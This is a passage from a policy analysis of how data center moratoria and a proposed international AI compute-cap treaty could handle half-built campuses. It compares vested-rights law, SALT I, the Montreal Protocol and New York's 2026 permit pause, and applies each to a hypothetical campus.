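Maine's legislature was the first in the country to pass a statewide data center moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. According to NEWSru.co.il, she said she would have supported the bill if it had exempted construction that had already begun at the former Androscoggin Mill. Hughes faced much the same choice over the Mutsu in 1921, and he gave way to get an agreement. Exempting one site would have been a small concession for a statewide freeze, unless other developers had then demanded the same.

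Several other disputes are about whether the local government had the power to act, so they offer little guidance on vested rights. After Hill County became the first Texas county to adopt a moratorium, the developer RCM Hill sued for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally lack zoning authority. The commissioners rescinded the moratorium two weeks after adopting it, WilmerHale reports, and the developer dropped the suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees. In California, a developer is challenging Imperial County's emergency moratorium, arguing that the county has not shown a current and immediate threat to the public. At a hearing on 28 July, the court pressed the county to identify the irreparable harm that justified the moratorium.

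A national legislature would have broader powers than a Texas county, so it could probably survive the argument that defeated Hill County. Still, the county retreated quickly, which suggests that a small government facing a $100 million claim may exempt a project without finding out whether the builder had a right to finish it.

On 20 November 2026, Legal 500 still described the case law on data center moratoria as scarce. Suits over moratoria in Eagan, Minnesota, and Urbana, Ohio, date from June. Anyone predicting how an American court would treat a half-built AI campus must therefore rely mostly on older disputes about other kinds of buildings.

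### Why most projects escaped

If vested rights were very generous, we would expect moratoria to stop few projects, and they have stopped few. SemiAnalysis checked the data centers in areas with moratoria project by project and found that about 2.3 GW out of 21 GW, or 11 percent, was likely to be delayed, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* in October 2026. The count would have been larger if it had included a freeze on environmental permits in Texas.

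Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, date the firm's original analysis to September and give a narrower figure of 1.5 GW facing delay, out of roughly 20 GW under local restrictions. The larger October total probably includes New York's statewide pause on environmental permits.

The evidence doesn't support crediting vested rights with all of the other 18.7 GW. Barkin and colleagues write that most of this capacity either "already had protections" or would need the frozen permit only after the pause ended, but they do not separate the two groups. Tom's Hardware adds that some moratoria did not cover the site at all. So an unknown part of the 18.7 GW escaped because the developer held approvals that the moratorium left alone, and the rest escaped because of timing or location. Even the first group includes more than vested rights in the strict sense,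 because if a council never tried to revoke a permit, the builder's right to keep it was never tested.

A developer can wait out a nine-month pause, but a standing cap has no end date, so it would still apply to a project that needed its next approval in a year's time. Drafters could also write the cap to cover every site in the country, so that developers couldn't avoid it by building elsewhere in the country. Only projects with protected approvals could then go ahead despite the cap, and nobody has published how many gigawatts they total.

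Rystad Energy's analysts say that most moratoria affect only projects still awaiting approval, which make up 16 percent of the planned capacity they expect to materialize. If the qualifying act were holding the necessary approvals, roughly 84 percent of the expected capacity would qualify. The analysts also estimate that about half of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction or has a roof. If the qualifying act were construction, only that half would qualify. The two percentages have different bases, so one cannot be subtracted from the other, but they suggest that a permit-based rule would exempt far more capacity than a construction-based one.

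Figures from SemiAnalysis support the same conclusion. About 25 GW of the 33.8 GW due in its top 20 states in 2027 was under construction at the start of November 2026. The firm expects another 62.2 GW across the country in 2028 and says most of it has not been started. A strict rule with a cut-off date that November would have exempted most of the 2027 buildings but not most of the 2028 ones. An early rule might have exempted much of the 2028 capacity as well. All these totals include ordinary data centers and sites too small for the cap to affect, so they can be used to compare the rules but not to estimate how much oversized AI capacity each would exempt.

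A building permit also does not give a data center every approval it needs to operate. Texas froze approvals for large grid connections in August 2026 and environmental permits in September, and the second freeze caught developers who had planned to generate their own power. Barkin and colleagues write that a project cannot carry out work that needs an approval the state has stopped issuing. The Mondaq legal article *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals For Statewide Audit, Stops Short Of Ban* stresses that the August directive does not prevent companies from enforcing existing rights. But an existing right to construct a building may be of little use to a developer who has no right to connect it to power.

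Texas resumed its environmental reviews on 17 November, and the governor-elect has promised a new moratorium from 19 January. Rystad Energy observes that some developers now have a reason to apply early for stormwater permits, which would let them clear land before the moratorium starts. If clearing land were enough to earn the right to complete a project, a fairly routine permit application would be the first step towards an exemption for a gigawatt data center.

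### Strict and early rules on the example campus

On the example campus, capped at 500 MW, A and half of B are running, C is a finished shell and D is only foundations. Suppose the owner has valid building permits for all four and began work before anyone proposed a cap.

Under a strict rule, A and B are safe, and so is C, because a completed shell is substantial physical work by almost any standard. The owner can finish 750 MW. D is harder to decide. Its foundations are physical work paid for in reliance on a permit, so a court that considers only the amount spent might well protect the building. A court that compares that amount with the final cost would find it a tiny fraction, because chips account for most of the final cost. By that measure even C is in some doubt, since its owner has spent at most about 30 percent of the final cost. Drafters who want C to qualify should therefore measure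 spending against the cost of the building without its computers.

An early vesting rule protects all four buildings, because the owner must have filed complete applications to get the permits. The campus reaches 1,000 MW, twice the cap. If the owner had also filed a complete application for four more 250 MW buildings on the field next door, those would qualify too, even though construction there had not begun by the cut-off date. The site could then grow to 2,000 MW, four times the cap.

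Suppose instead that the government had announced the cap six months before the cut-off date, and that the owner had poured D's foundations in the fifth month after the announcement. Under the usual test, the owner would probably lose the right to finish D because of the good-faith requirement. That requirement would make no difference under an early rule based only on the application date, if the owner had filed before the announcement. A drafter who prefers the early rule for its simplicity would need to add a separate test for applications rushed in to beat the cap.

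Zoning permits also leave open what the owner may do inside a protected building. A permit for a 250 MW data center covers walls, noise, water and perhaps power, but is unlikely to specify computing capacity in H100-equivalents. If the cap limits computing capacity, the owner of C can argue that the right to finish a data center includes the right to fill it with chips and to replace them with better ones in four years. The government can reply that it promised only a building. A completion right should specify how much computing capacity it allows as well as which buildings it covers, because otherwise this dispute is almost certain.

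Thailand is trying a middle course between stopping projects and letting them finish. A senior official said in September 2026 that the government lacked the power to suspend the 49 data centers under construction there, so it asked their owners to pause voluntarily. Its new law will still apply to those projects after an adjustment period, Tom's Hardware reports. An adjustment period works for the rules that Thailand expects to write, on matters such as cooling and water, because an owner can change the cooling in a finished building. It works less well for a limit on size. The owner of the example campus could comply after the adjustment period only by leaving halls empty, which would have the same effect as the stop rule, but a year or two later and after more spending.

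### From a town to a treaty

A vested right settles a dispute between a builder and the government that gave it permission. An AI treaty would be a promise between governments, and the others never gave the builder permission. If Texas had approved a gigawatt campus, China would owe the campus's owner nothing. Chinese negotiators could fairly say that the United States should compensate its own builders instead of asking for a larger site.

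The good-faith test is also much weaker for a compute cap than for zoning. A town and a developer often want different things, so the permit office provides some check on the builder. In a race to build AI, the state that issues the permits may want the campus finished as badly as the company does. It could approve fifty sites in the week before the cut-off date. All fifty companies might have acted in good faith on valid permits, and the other signatories would still feel cheated.

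Someone also has to judge vested rights claims. If ECO TIP West and Chatham County disagree about what rights $11 million in spending secured, they can go to a court that both must obey. Signatories to a treaty would have to create such a body or let each state judge its own builders, and each state would have a strong incentive to find its builders' spending substantial.

The harm also falls on different people. Neighbors who dislike a large data center can vote out the council that approved it, and the damage mostly stays nearby. The proposals for international caps address catastrophic risks from advanced AI, which would reach people in countries that had no say in the permit, and it is hard to see why one county's approval should bind them.

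The vested rights doctrine would matter again when each government applied the treaty at home. A government whose courts protect vested rights strongly might find it slow or expensive to stop a half-built campus, while another could order construction to stop immediately. The first might then ask for a completion right in the treaty, and the second might suspect that the legal difficulty was an excuse. The negotiators would do better to agree on one act that qualifies a project to finish in every country. Preferably, it would be something foreign inspectors could see, such as a foundation or a roof, because they would have to take another state's word for what a county official had approved and when.

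## The case for letting begun work finish: treaties that exempted construction under way

Zoning law protects a builder because officials approved the project. Governments have a more practical reason to exempt unfinished work from a treaty: a state with half-paid-for plants can refuse to sign. Negotiators who hold this view offer the exemption in exchange for a freeze. They let the other side count its unfinished plants in the baseline, the level from which the treaty measures its limits, if it agrees not to start more.

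Two treaties that imposed limits also let unfinished work continue. In the Interim Agreement of 1972, which came out of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Only the Montreal Protocol set a deadline for finishing the work.

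### What the Interim Agreement allowed

The *Interim Agreement* (Federation of American Scientists, 1972) set separate rules for land and sea. On land, it barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build more fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles after 1 July 1972. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it on 26 May, so both sides had five weeks' notice. An attached statement allowed both sides to complete launchers that were "under active construction" on the day of signature.

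The treaty did not forbid starting a silo in June, but the attached statement did not guarantee that a silo begun then could be finished. A facility cap could avoid this gap by using the same date to ban new construction and to decide which existing projects may be finished.

The agreement did not enter into force until 3 October. Each side promised to do nothing before then that the agreement would prohibit, unless one of them announced that it would not ratify. Without that promise, the July date would not have bound either side until October. An AI treaty would need a similar promise, because builders can put up a large data center in less time than many treaties take to ratify.

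At sea, the agreement limited each side to the missile launchers and modern missile submarines that were "operational and under construction" on the day it was signed, and a protocol specified the numbers.

| | Launchers before any replacement | Maximum launchers | Maximum modern submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 656 | 710 | 44 |
| Soviet Union | 740 | 950 | 62 |

To go above the first figure, a side had to retire one older launcher, on land or at sea, for each new one. It had to begin dismantling the old launchers when the replacement submarine started sea trials.

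### How much unfinished work this covered

The agreement gives no number for silos, so the Americans calculated the Soviet limit by adding unfinished launchers to finished ones. In Senate testimony in March 1973, Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, estimated that the Soviet Union had 1,527 land-based launchers in operation in mid-1972 and was still finishing 60 small silos and 31 large ones (circulated within NATO in Seik, 1973, *Published Material Related to Nuclear Defence*). That made a total of 1,618. The United States had 1,054 and was building none.

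The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972) counted only 25 new large silos, which would give a total of 1,612. A difference of six silos hardly mattered in a force of that size, but an AI treaty that didn't list the exempt buildings could lead to a much larger disagreement.

Finishing the silos increased the Soviet lead on land from 473 launchers to 564, but it enlarged the Soviet force by only 6 percent. The CIA also judged that the big Soviet silo programs of the 1960s had already ended. The Soviet Union therefore gave up little on land by accepting the freeze, which makes the freeze weak evidence that an exemption can persuade a government to stop a program it wants to continue.

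The exemption mattered far more at sea. In October 1972 the CIA counted 27 operational submarines of the Yankee class, the main modern Soviet type, with 16 launchers each, or 432 in all. Of the 740 launchers in the Soviet baseline, Moorer attributed 710 to modern submarines and 30 to older nuclear-powered ones. So the Soviet Union could increase its modern submarine launchers by almost two-thirds before it had to retire anything. It had fewer operational submarine launchers than the United States when it signed, and the exemption let it overtake the Americans.

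The agreement also allowed modernization, so a finished silo could receive better missiles. It barred only a "significant" increase in a silo's dimensions, which the two delegations took to mean more than 10 to 15 percent. Moorer warned that the Soviet Union could legally fill its silos with about 300 heavy missiles, each carrying several independently aimed warheads. A cap measured in megawatts would similarly let owners install faster chips in a finished data center.

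### Were there 42 submarines or 48?

The Soviet Union could put each submarine in the baseline to sea without scrapping anything, so the two sides argued over when a submarine's construction begins. Smith (1972) reported in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation* that the American definition covered submarines on building ways, in launch basins, being fitted out or on sea trials. The American delegation had proposed this wording on 3 May, but the Soviet side had not accepted it.

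The Soviet Union said it had 48 modern submarines. According to Moorer, the Americans could account for 42, with 30 already launched and about 12 in the assembly halls. The Soviets said that yards elsewhere were making large sections of the rest. This could have been true, because a shipyard can do a lot of work on a submarine before any of it reaches the assembly hall, just as a data center's owner may pay a factory to build power and cooling modules before construction begins at the site.

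The Americans had made the problem worse. *Memorandum From Philip Odeen and Helmut Sonnenfeldt* informed Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that intelligence analysts had mistaken a slowdown in Soviet submarine building for an acceleration. The inflated estimates had reached Soviet negotiators through press leaks and the chief American delegate, Gerard Smith. Even the corrected count left the number of launchers uncertain, because each of the twelve boats in the halls might carry 12 or 16. Inspectors of a half-built data center would have the same difficulty, since they could measure the shell but could not tell from it which chips the owner would install.

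On 21 May 1972, Kissinger told Smith to reject 48 submarines as the Soviet starting point and insist on about 41 to 43 (Kissinger 1972, *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*). He needed the lower figure because Congress would expect the Soviet Union to retire old submarines on its way to 62.

Four days later he argued about it in Moscow with Leonid Smirnov, a deputy chairman of the Soviet Council of Ministers, and Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* shows that they agreed on the final ceilings of 62 submarines and 950 launchers but disagreed about the number of launchers to start counting from. Smirnov multiplied 48 submarines by 16 launchers to get 768, while the Americans had proposed 740.

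The two sides settled on 740 launchers, including those on old nuclear submarines. The Soviet side refused to include about 70 missiles on old diesel submarines, and Kissinger agreed to leave them out as long as any modern missile put on a diesel submarine counted toward the limit of 950.

The negotiators chose the figure of 740 partly for convenience, because it fitted both the intelligence and the ceiling they wanted. Smith explained that the CIA's estimates ranged from 708 to 752 launchers, counting those on the old submarines. The Soviet Union also had 209 old land-based missiles it could trade in, and subtracting these from the ceiling of 950 gave 741, which the Americans rounded down. Drafters of a facility cap could also negotiate a baseline by listing each exempt site with an agreed number of megawatts, since a number is easier to enforce than the phrase "under construction".

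Accusations of cheating continued even with numerical limits. In the Aviation Week article *Soviet Submarines Violate Pact*, Robinson claimed that the Soviet Union was operating 64 missile submarines and had three more ready for sea. The agreement had already expired in October 1977, but both sides had said they would keep to it. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists another allegation, that the Soviet Union had broken the ban on new launchers by building special silos for launch control. The submarine charge was at least simple to assess, because anyone who accepted the count could compare it with the limit of 62.

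### Why the Americans paid the price

*Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from Kissinger's office, anticipated the complaint that the agreement ratified Soviet superiority and answered it by comparing the agreement with having none. Soviet yards were producing eight or nine missile submarines a year. Without the agreement, the Soviet Union would have 80 to 85 modern ones after five years, instead of the 62 it was allowed. The United States had no new submarines due before 1978 and no plans for more land-based missiles, so it gave up almost nothing it would otherwise have built.

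These notes were meant to sell the treaty, and the projection depends on Soviet yards keeping up their pace. Odeen and Sonnenfeldt's memorandum is better evidence because it was private advice. They thought the American proposal might have met resistance partly because it let the Soviet Union complete only about 41 modern submarines, fewer than the Americans had believed. They recommended letting the Soviet Union trade old land-based missiles for new submarine launchers, so that the freeze would include submarines at all. They considered this worthwhile, although the Joint Chiefs opposed unequal totals. In this case at least, American officials saw generous treatment of future and unfinished submarines as necessary to get a limit.

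### Montreal's Article 2(6), clause by clause

The Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* listed among the Montreal Protocol's loopholes that the Soviet Union could complete CFC plants already under construction. The treaty paragraph that allows this, available in the University of Oslo's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, names no country and sets several conditions.

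A country could use the exemption only if it was not operating under Article 5, which gave developing countries extra time. Its plant had to be under construction or "contracted for" before 16 September 1987, the day governments adopted the protocol, so a contracted plant could qualify even if construction had not begun by then.

This contract test alone would have encouraged governments to sign contracts in the last week of negotiations. But national legislation also had to have provided for the plant before 1 January 1987, more than eight months earlier, so a government could not qualify by acting at the last minute.

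If the plant qualified, the country could add the plant's output to its 1986 production, the baseline for later limits. The added output was then subject to the same cuts as the rest. The treaty called for a cut of 20 percent of the baseline, then a further 30 percent. Suppose a country's baseline was 100,000 tonnes and a new plant added 10,000. Applied to production, the two cuts would leave the country with a limit of 55,000 tonnes instead of 50,000, so the plant would then add only 5,000 tonnes to the limit.

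The plant had to be complete by 31 December 1990, the last day of the Soviet five-year plan for 1986 to 1990. That plan probably explains both the deadline and the reference to national legislation.

Finally, the new production could not raise the country's consumption above half a kilogram per person a year. The Soviet Union had roughly 285 million people, so its ceiling would have been about 140,000 tonnes a year, with each chemical weighted by the damage it does to ozone. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, so a country could stay under the ceiling by selling the extra output abroad. A compute treaty should put its ceiling on installed capacity, because a data center can serve foreign customers without exporting its chips.

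The next paragraph of the treaty required the country to notify the secretariat by the time it added the production. Another paragraph offered an alternative to new allowances. As printed in the Turkish environment ministry's *Montreal Protocol*, it let a country that had produced less than 25,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986 transfer production to or from another country, provided that the two countries' combined output stayed within the limits.

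It is hard to establish how much capacity relied on Article 2(6). The half-kilogram ceiling gives an upper limit for total Soviet consumption but does not show how much the unfinished plants contributed. Reporting under the treaty was also poor. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) had to ask members for their 1986 figures six times, and warned that nobody could calculate consumption levels without complete data. The Montreal clause is a good model for drafting, but there is little evidence of how well it worked.

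### A finishing deadline for AI campuses

The two treaties differ most in what they required after the cut-off date.

| | SALT I silos | SALT I submarines | Montreal plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying act | Active construction | Construction, with no agreed definition | Construction or a contract, plus national legislation |
| Cut-off date | 26 May 1972 | 26 May 1972 | 16 September 1987, or 1 January 1987 for the legislation |
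| Finishing deadline | None | None | 31 December 1990 |
| Ceiling | None in the text | 740 Soviet launchers, or 950 with replacements | Half a kilogram of consumption per person |

Without a deadline, the owner of an exempt foundation could leave it unused for years until better chips came out, or sell the site to a company that wanted the exemption. A deadline also gives inspectors a date after which any new construction above the cap is a violation.

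The Montreal Protocol's deadline came 39 months after the protocol was adopted, which would be too long for AI. If computing per megawatt kept rising at its recent pace, a data hall filled with chips on the last day could do roughly three times as much computing as the same hall filled on the cut-off date. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites Epoch AI's build times of 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt-scale data center and about four months for the fastest buildout so far. Finke uses these figures to choose a notice period for leaving a treaty, but they also suggest that a deadline of one or two years would be enough to finish a half-built site that has a power supply.

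A short deadline would be difficult to meet because of power, since transformers and grid connections can take longer than it allows. It would favor owners with gas turbines and lead others to ask for extensions. Drafters should probably choose a slightly longer deadline and refuse extensions, because nearly every owner who finishes late will be able to blame a supplier.

A Montreal-style clause for AI campuses might read as follows:

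> A Party may let an owner finish a building that takes a site above the cap if the owner had completed its foundations or signed a binding construction contract before the cut-off date. A public authority must also have approved the building at least six months before that date. The owner must install and switch on the building's chips within 24 months of the cut-off date and may not add any afterward. Exempt buildings may not take a site above 150 percent of the cap or the Party's total AI computing capacity above its national ceiling. Before work continues, the Party must notify the treaty secretariat of each building's location, power and maximum capacity in H100-equivalents.

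The clause requires approval by a public authority because few legislatures vote on individual data centers. A strict copy of the Montreal Protocol's test would exclude most private campuses, while a government with a central plan could write all of its own campuses into law. The figures of 24 months and 150 percent are only examples.

On the hypothetical campus, A and B together reach the 500 MW cap and need no exemption, as long as the cap lets B fill its racks. C and D both have foundations. Suppose officials also approved them early enough to qualify for an exemption. The 750 MW site ceiling would let the owner finish only one, presumably C, whose shell is complete. C could probably meet the deadline with its own turbines. If it has to wait three years for grid power, the owner stays at 500 MW with an empty building.

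Without the site ceiling, the owner could try to finish D as well. D already has its foundations, so with its own turbines it might start running before the deadline, but the owner would have to leave any unfilled racks empty.

A clause modeled on SALT I's rule for silos would let the owner finish all four buildings, a total of 1,000 MW, at any time. If negotiators accepted the Soviet view of when construction begins, a fifth building might qualify because a factory was already making its cooling modules. The site could then reach 1,250 MW, two and a half times the cap.

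### Does the exemption lock in the leader?

An exemption for unfinished work most helps the country with the most work under way, which need not be the country already ahead. In 1972 the exemption helped the Soviet Union catch up at sea. Under the Montreal Protocol's limit of half a kilogram per person, countries that already used a lot of CFCs could also gain little from its exemption.

The United States seems to have both the most AI computing capacity and the most under construction. The property firms' construction figures for mid-2026 were more than ten times as high for North America as for Asia Pacific. Even allowing for differing definitions, an exemption for everything already under construction would almost certainly favor the United States, and China would have good reason to object.

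American negotiators could answer, as Kissinger's office did in 1972, that the lead might grow even faster without an agreement. The United States could accept this argument more easily then because it had other advantages. The agreement did not limit bombers or warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The United States had about 450 B-52 bombers to the Soviet Union's 190 heavy bombers, and it was about to double the number of warheads on its main land-based missiles. A country with few unfinished AI campuses would want comparable compensation.

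The Soviet Union claimed a right to build more submarines if America's NATO allies increased their own fleets, and Smith rejected the claim. The same argument would arise over an AI treaty if American companies finished exempt campuses in countries that had not joined it.

A per-person ceiling like Montreal's would produce odd results for AI, although it looks fairer. At 50 watts per person, the United States could have about 17 GW of AI data centers, slightly more than the 15.7 GW at all the sites Epoch AI tracks. The United Arab Emirates, with around 11 million people, could have 0.55 GW, slightly more than one campus at the 500 MW cap. China could have about 70 GW. This ceiling might leave room for most of the unfinished American campuses while letting China build far more than it has.

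SALT I's replacement rule would limit the leader more directly. The Soviet Union could go from 740 launchers, new and existing, to 950 only by retiring 210 old ones. Under a similar rule, the owner of the example campus could finish C only by closing equal capacity at another site above the cap. The treaty would have to measure the closed and new capacity in H100-equivalents, or the owner could replace 250 MW of old chips with 250 MW of much faster ones.

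## The case for a cut-off date in the past

Backdating the cut-off can remove most of the incentive to rush that a finish rule creates. If a government announces a cap in September and exempts only buildings that had foundations in March, a company gains nothing by pouring concrete the day after the announcement.

A cut-off date in the past also means officials don't have to judge builders' motives. Under zoning law's good-faith test, by contrast, a court may have to work out why a builder was in a hurry.

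The drawback is that some builders will have started after the cut-off date but before the announcement, without knowing about either. An earlier date increases their number, so most of the argument about backdating is over how far back to go.

### The day of the proposal

An obvious cut-off date is the day a government publishes its draft cap. The pending-ordinance rule in American zoning law works similarly. Suppose a town publishes a draft limit on data centers in March and adopts it in September, and a developer applies for a permit in May. If only the adoption date mattered, the limit wouldn't apply to the developer. Under a strict pending-ordinance rule, the town would judge the May application by the September limit. The developer couldn't claim to be surprised, since the draft was already public in May.

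A regulator could apply the same date to construction instead of paperwork, treating a building as new if work on it began after the draft came out. The regulator could then spend a year collecting comments without giving anyone a reason to start building. But this would slow construction before anyone had voted on the draft. If the draft fails, builders will have waited for nothing, so it should probably lapse after a fixed period.

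Tax authorities face a similar problem when buyers stock up before a rate rises. They could apply the new rate to unusually early purchases but not to ordinary ones. The equivalent for data centers would be to exempt work done at the builder's normal pace but not work the builder had brought forward. This is easier on a company with a steady building program, but officials would have to work out what its normal pace had been. SpaceX finished one expansion in about five months, so it could claim that almost any pace was normal.

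### New York's two cut-off dates

New York tried two quite different cut-off dates in 2026. State lawmakers began pushing for a data center moratorium around late April, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). In May, Governor Kathy Hochul told reporters she was not talking about a "flat-out moratorium" and did not want to be inhospitable to a growing industry.

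The New York State Assembly's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026), which the legislature passed on 4 June, would bar the state's Department of Environmental Conservation for one year from issuing permits for data centers of 20 MW or more. The bill exempts renewals and modifications of existing permits, and data centers "commencing construction on or before the effective date". It would take effect on the day it became law.

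The bill's cut-off date was still in the future when the bill passed. Hochul had until the end of the year to sign or veto it, so a builder might have almost seven months to start work and qualify. The bill does not define "commencing construction", so a builder could argue that clearing a field was enough. The Business Council of New York State's memo opposing the bill, *S.10642 (Gonzalez)/A .11560 (Rules/Barrett)*, said it was very unclear which projects the moratorium covered.

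On 14 July, Hochul issued her own moratorium, Executive Order 62, and left the bill unsigned. The order took effect on signing, according to SiliconANGLE's *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). It covers sites that consume or can consume at least 50 MW. The department must set aside every application for a discretionary permit to build or expand such a site unless officials had declared it complete before 14 July. The order excludes sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

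| | Legislature's bill | Executive Order 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest site covered | 20 MW | 50 MW |
| Qualifying act | Starting construction | An application that officials had declared complete |
| Cut-off date | The day the bill becomes law | The day before the order |
| Length of the pause | One year | Until the state finishes an environmental study, with no fixed deadline |

The order left developers no time to react, and it changed what they had to have done to qualify. A developer who read the June bill and poured foundations in early July would have qualified under the bill. Under the order, that developer would have to stop at the next step that needed a discretionary state permit, unless its application was already complete. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), a law firm's guide, confirms that the order has no exemption for construction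 already underway.

A government makes it hard for anyone to prepare if it waits until the last day to say which step qualifies a project. A builder who doesn't know whether the test will be a permit, a foundation or a chip order has to hurry on all three. Hochul may not have planned this effect. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, a member of her administration described the bill as complicated and the order as the fastest way to act while talks with the legislature continued.

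A weakness of the order's test is that it depends on when officials find an application complete, which the builder does not control. Two companies could have filed on the same day in May, and only the one with the faster reviewer would have escaped the pause. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* lists this kind of unequal treatment as an unsettled legal question, along with whether developers who have already invested heavily hold vested rights. If a facility cap used a similar test, it should use the date the builder filed an application that later proved complete.

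A past date also does not close other ways around a rule. The law firm Davis Polk's client note *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) suggests that developers consider whether they can restructure a project to fall below 50 MW. It adds that projects can still go forward if they need only routine state approvals, such as coverage under an existing general permit for water discharge. The moratorium does not affect local permits either. Another New York bill would have frozen both state and local permits, according to JD Supra's *New York Proposes Moratorium On Data Center Permits*.

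### Did anyone rush?

Forty days passed between the legislature's vote and the governor's order. If builders hurry when a rule is public but not yet final, there might be signs of it in the state's records from those weeks.

Large power users in New York file connection requests with the grid operator. At the end of May, the queue held 53 requests totaling 13,949 MW, including some from factories, according to a report to the state's reliability council (NYSRC, 2026). A month earlier, it held 51 requests totaling 12,670 MW (NYSRC, 2026). The May data end four days before the legislature voted, so they can only serve as a baseline.

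The baseline shows that requests had slowed well before the vote. Of those still in the queue, 26 dated from 2025, totaling about 8,700 MW, or roughly 730 MW a month. Only six dated from the first five months of 2026, totaling 1,110 MW. Two of those six, totaling 750 MW, arrived in May, when lawmakers were already pushing for a moratorium. These two may not mark the start of a rush, because the table places one of them in Clearfield County, Pennsylvania, where New York's permit rules don't apply.

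Later counts are rougher. The sponsor's June announcement, the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, reported 28 large data centers in the grid queue. According to WXXI News, Hochul was citing 30 pending applications by October. If both figures cover the same thing, there was no great surge, but they may not.

The grid queue also doesn't show whether builders rushed to qualify, because filing a grid request in June would not have qualified a project under either measure. A company hoping to qualify under the bill would have started digging, and one that foresaw the order would have pressed the department to declare its application complete. Better evidence would be the number of sites that broke ground and the number of applications that officials declared complete between 4 June and 13 July. None of the law firms' accounts of the order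 includes either figure.

So New York is poor evidence on whether builders rush. Few probably did. In May, Hochul had ruled out a moratorium, and a company that believed her would have expected a veto or a milder bill. Six weeks is also a short time to prepare an environmental application for a large site and get officials to accept it as complete.

The bill may yet provide a better test. Hochul had taken no action on it by 23 November, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). Two days later, a reporter said in WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026) that she still had to decide by the end of the year. The bill would cover a 40 MW site, which the order does not. The owner of such a site therefore has a reason to start construction before she decides, and will lose little by starting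 early if she vetoes the bill.

### Between signature and entry into force

A treaty, unlike an executive order, usually has to be ratified before it takes effect. Until then, every company with an oversized project knows that a cap is coming but is not yet subject to it.

International law provides some protection. Under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has already consented to be bound has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, unless that is unduly delayed.

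Article 18 would do little to prevent a rush to build. If a country's companies started five oversized campuses after signature, their government could argue that five campuses do not defeat the purpose of a worldwide agreement. If the treaty let companies finish campuses started before a future cut-off date, the government could add that the text allowed these five. The duty also falls on states, so a government that wanted to comply would still need power under its own law to stop a private builder.

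With a cut-off date in the past, the length of ratification would no longer affect who was exempt. If the treaty exempted only buildings that had foundations six months before signature, a company that laid foundations after that date would have to bring its site under the cap when the treaty entered into force, whether that took four months or four years. The Montreal Protocol's early date for national legislation worked in much the same way.

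But the company could still run the site in the meantime. If a campus opened one year after signature and had to shrink after three, the company could train models there for two years and keep them afterward. Some companies would also bet that the treaty would never enter into force. A cut-off date in the past prevents new exemptions but doesn't limit what anyone does before the treaty enters into force, so negotiators would need a second provision, such as SALT I's promise to respect the limits during that period.

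Governments may find a past date harder to agree on than a future one, because everyone can see who would benefit. If the test is whether a site had chips running, a cut-off date in early September 2025 would exempt neither Colossus 2 nor Meta's Hyperion, while one in early April 2026 would exempt only Colossus 2. Anyone proposing either date would in effect be proposing a list of companies. It might be more honest to negotiate the list openly, as negotiators did with the Soviet launchers in 1972.

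### The example campus a year earlier

A year ago on the hypothetical campus, A was already running, B was only foundations, and C and D were bare land. Now B is half full, C is a shell and D is foundations. The table shows how many megawatts the owner could eventually run, depending on the cap, the qualifying act and the cut-off date. It assumes the owner may always fill the site up to the cap.

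| Cap and qualifying act | Cut-off date today | Cut-off date a year ago |
|---|---|---|
| 500 MW, foundations | 1,000 | 500 |
| 500 MW, finished shell | 750 | 500 |
| 250 MW, foundations | 1,000 | 500 |
| 250 MW, finished shell | 750 | 250 |

With a 500 MW cap, setting the cut-off date a year earlier brings the campus down to the cap under either test. A and B fit within the cap, so they need no exemption, and C and D cannot get one. The outcome for the owner is the same as under a stop rule that let it fill B's racks.

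With a cap of 250 MW, the outcome again depends on the qualifying act. B already had its foundations a year ago, so under the looser test the owner can finish it and run twice the cap. Under the stricter test only A qualifies, and B has to shut down even though half its racks are already working. A past date can therefore be harsher than a stop rule, because it may close a hall that has opened since that date, while a stop rule would normally only prevent the next one from opening.

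Backdating also makes a loose test less dangerous. If the cut-off date is today, a test based on foundations rather than finished shells adds 250 MW to the campus at either cap, but if the date is a year ago and the cap is 500 MW, it adds nothing. A government that isn't sure it can defend a strict test in court might prefer a loose test with an earlier date.

### Builders who knew nothing

The owner of C can fairly call this retroactive. It finished the shell with valid permits, when no law limited the size of a data center. Under the usual vested rights test, it might well have had the right to complete the data center.

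A defender of backdating can reply that the cap limits what the owner may run from now on, as a new pollution limit might for an old factory, and doesn't punish the owner for anything it did last year. This reasonably answers the charge of punishing lawful conduct, but the owner still doesn't get back the money it spent on C. Taking away C also goes further than necessary if the aim is only to defeat a rush, because the owner built the shell before there was any reason to rush.

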